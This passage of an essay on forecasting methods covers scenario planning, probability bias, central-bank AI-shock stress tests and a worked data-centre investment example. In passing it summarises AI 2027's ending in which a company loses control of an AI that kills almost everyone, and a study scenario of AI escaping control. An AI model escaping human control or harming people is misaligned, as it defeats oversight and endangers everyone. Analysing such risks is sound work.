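| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |

A forecaster who raises their estimate for a disaster after reading a scenario may be correcting an oversight or adding a new error, and we can't tell which from the increase alone.

People also overlook cases that nobody names. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, participants saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the experimenters removed several major branches, participants raised their estimate for "all other problems" from 8 to only 14 percent, when they should have raised it to about 47 percent. A company that draws up four scenarios will probably give too little weight to possibilities outside them.

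Controlled studies of scenario exercises are few and give mixed results. Philip Tetlock asked specialists on Canada and Japan to work through possible futures for those countries, and their probabilities added up to well over 100 percent. The more open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, were further off than the others. But in a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a choice was worded. None of these studies measured whether organizations that use scenarios make better decisions over many years, which is what Shell's admirers claim.

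According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's method was never really about predicting the future. That answers the complaint that scenarios are inaccurate only if readers don't mentally convert them into probabilities. One safeguard is to give the scenarios probabilities that add up to 100 percent, including a share for anything not on the list. Another is to avoid probabilities altogether. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed grading outcomes by how much they would surprise a person. These grades don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding a scenario doesn't change the grades of the others. *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* notes that Shell's planners saw the resemblance to their own work in the 1980s, though later writers mostly forgot it.

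### Scenarios for AI

*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario in the field. It extends trends in computing power and in AI's ability to do research, and describes the companies and politics month by month. Late in 2027 the story splits into two endings. In one, the leading American company races against China and loses control of its AI, which kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control. By its authors' own grading, events have moved somewhat more slowly than the scenario predicted.

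Many readers took AI 2027 for a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027, although its authors thought it would probably arrive later. The story's detail probably contributed to this. But detail also makes a story less likely to happen as written, even when each claim is likely. If a scenario makes 20 claims, and each has a 90 percent chance of being right if the earlier ones are, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

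*AI 2027* is partly a stress test because its two endings follow from different decisions made in the same situation. But neither ending includes a collapse in investment or a war that cuts off the chip supply, so the scenario doesn't test the trends in computing power against an outside shock.

Central banks have begun to examine such shocks. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* includes a scenario in which investors lose confidence in AI's profits. American share prices fall by 45 percent over six quarters, companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe debt, and British output falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit causes about half of the fall in output, and lower share prices cause about a third. The Bank concluded that British banks could cope because they had already passed stress tests with worse recessions.

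That conclusion depends on government bond markets continuing to work, as they did in the scenario. The Bank acknowledges that the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had failed. The scenario also leaves out vast job losses, the shock that many people fear most. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) linked the Bank's plans to that fear in March, but the July analysis leaves the labour market for later work. It lists events that disrupt chip supplies as a risk but does not estimate their effects. In a separate test of private investment firms, geopolitical events do disrupt supply chains, and the British economy shrinks by 4 percent, according to Reuters' *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). A scenario combining the two would resemble a war over Taiwan more closely than either does alone.

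A Stanford University study, *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, sets out five scenarios for 2075, including a nuclear war that begins in 2055, AI that escapes control around 2050, and leaks of synthetic organisms from laboratories. It describes each scenario using 19 indicators, such as economic growth and trade, and then combines the scenarios. The modelled world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but three to five at once put it on a path towards extinction.

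These results mostly reflect the study's assumptions. In most cases, even a "high" shock slows growth without reversing it. If annual growth drops from 3 percent to 1.5 percent, the economy is 31 percent below its old path after 25 years but has never shrunk, which would be a very mild outcome for a nuclear war. The result for combined catastrophes depends on how strongly the study assumes they amplify one another, and no past case exists from which to measure this. The result is still a useful reminder to include combinations in a list of possible breaks.

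### Combining the methods

These methods have different enough weaknesses that a forecaster can use them together. Suppose a company with $35 million in reserve must decide whether to build a large data centre now, or build half and pay for an option on the rest. All numbers here are invented.

1. **Extend the trend and write down its conditions.** The company projects demand for computing two years ahead, assuming that chips keep arriving, customers keep spending and the law doesn't change.
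2. **List the breaks by their consequences.** A blockade, a war and an earthquake could all stop deliveries of chips, and the company would face much the same problem each time. Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden have planned this way for the loss of utilities, transport or health care, according to the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). The list should have a line for anything else.
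3. **Give each line a rough probability.** Base rates help where they exist, and the total must be 100 percent.
4. **Test the decision in every case.** The table shows the company's yearly profit or loss, in millions of dollars, after it has paid its lenders.

| What happens | Probability | Build everything | Build half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 70% | +40 | +25 |
| New chips stop arriving | 5% | −30 | −5 |
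| Investors and customers pull back | 15% | −45 | −10 |
| A law halts large training runs | 5% | −40 | −10 |
| Anything else | 5% | −45 | −10 |
| Average | | +15.5 | +14.8 |

On average, building everything is slightly better than building half, unless the breaks have a combined probability of more than about 32 percent. A company that cares only about the average therefore only needs to know which side of 32 percent it is on. The choice is clearer if the company cares about survival. Building everything bankrupts it in three of the four breaks, and those three have a combined probability of 25 percent. Even if the company has overestimated each probability twofold, the risk of bankruptcy is 12.5 percent. Building half doesn't bankrupt it in any of the four, and costs it less than a million dollars a year on average.

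5. **Choose signs to watch for, and decide in advance what to do about them.** A short list is easier to use. In Denmark, a team of experts called the Pandora Cell picks three to five concrete problems for crisis managers to look out for. The data-centre company might watch delivery times for chips, the interest rates that AI companies pay on their bonds, and the progress of any bill to halt training.

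Committing to act on a sign matters as much as choosing one. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) notes that defence planners had undoubtedly considered a new land war in Europe before 2022, but governments had not paid for an adequate response. It recommends asking what an organization would regret not having done. The company could decide now to give up its option if AI companies' borrowing costs rise by two percentage points relative to safe debt. It should also choose a favourable sign, such as a year of above-trend demand, that would lead it to build the second half early.
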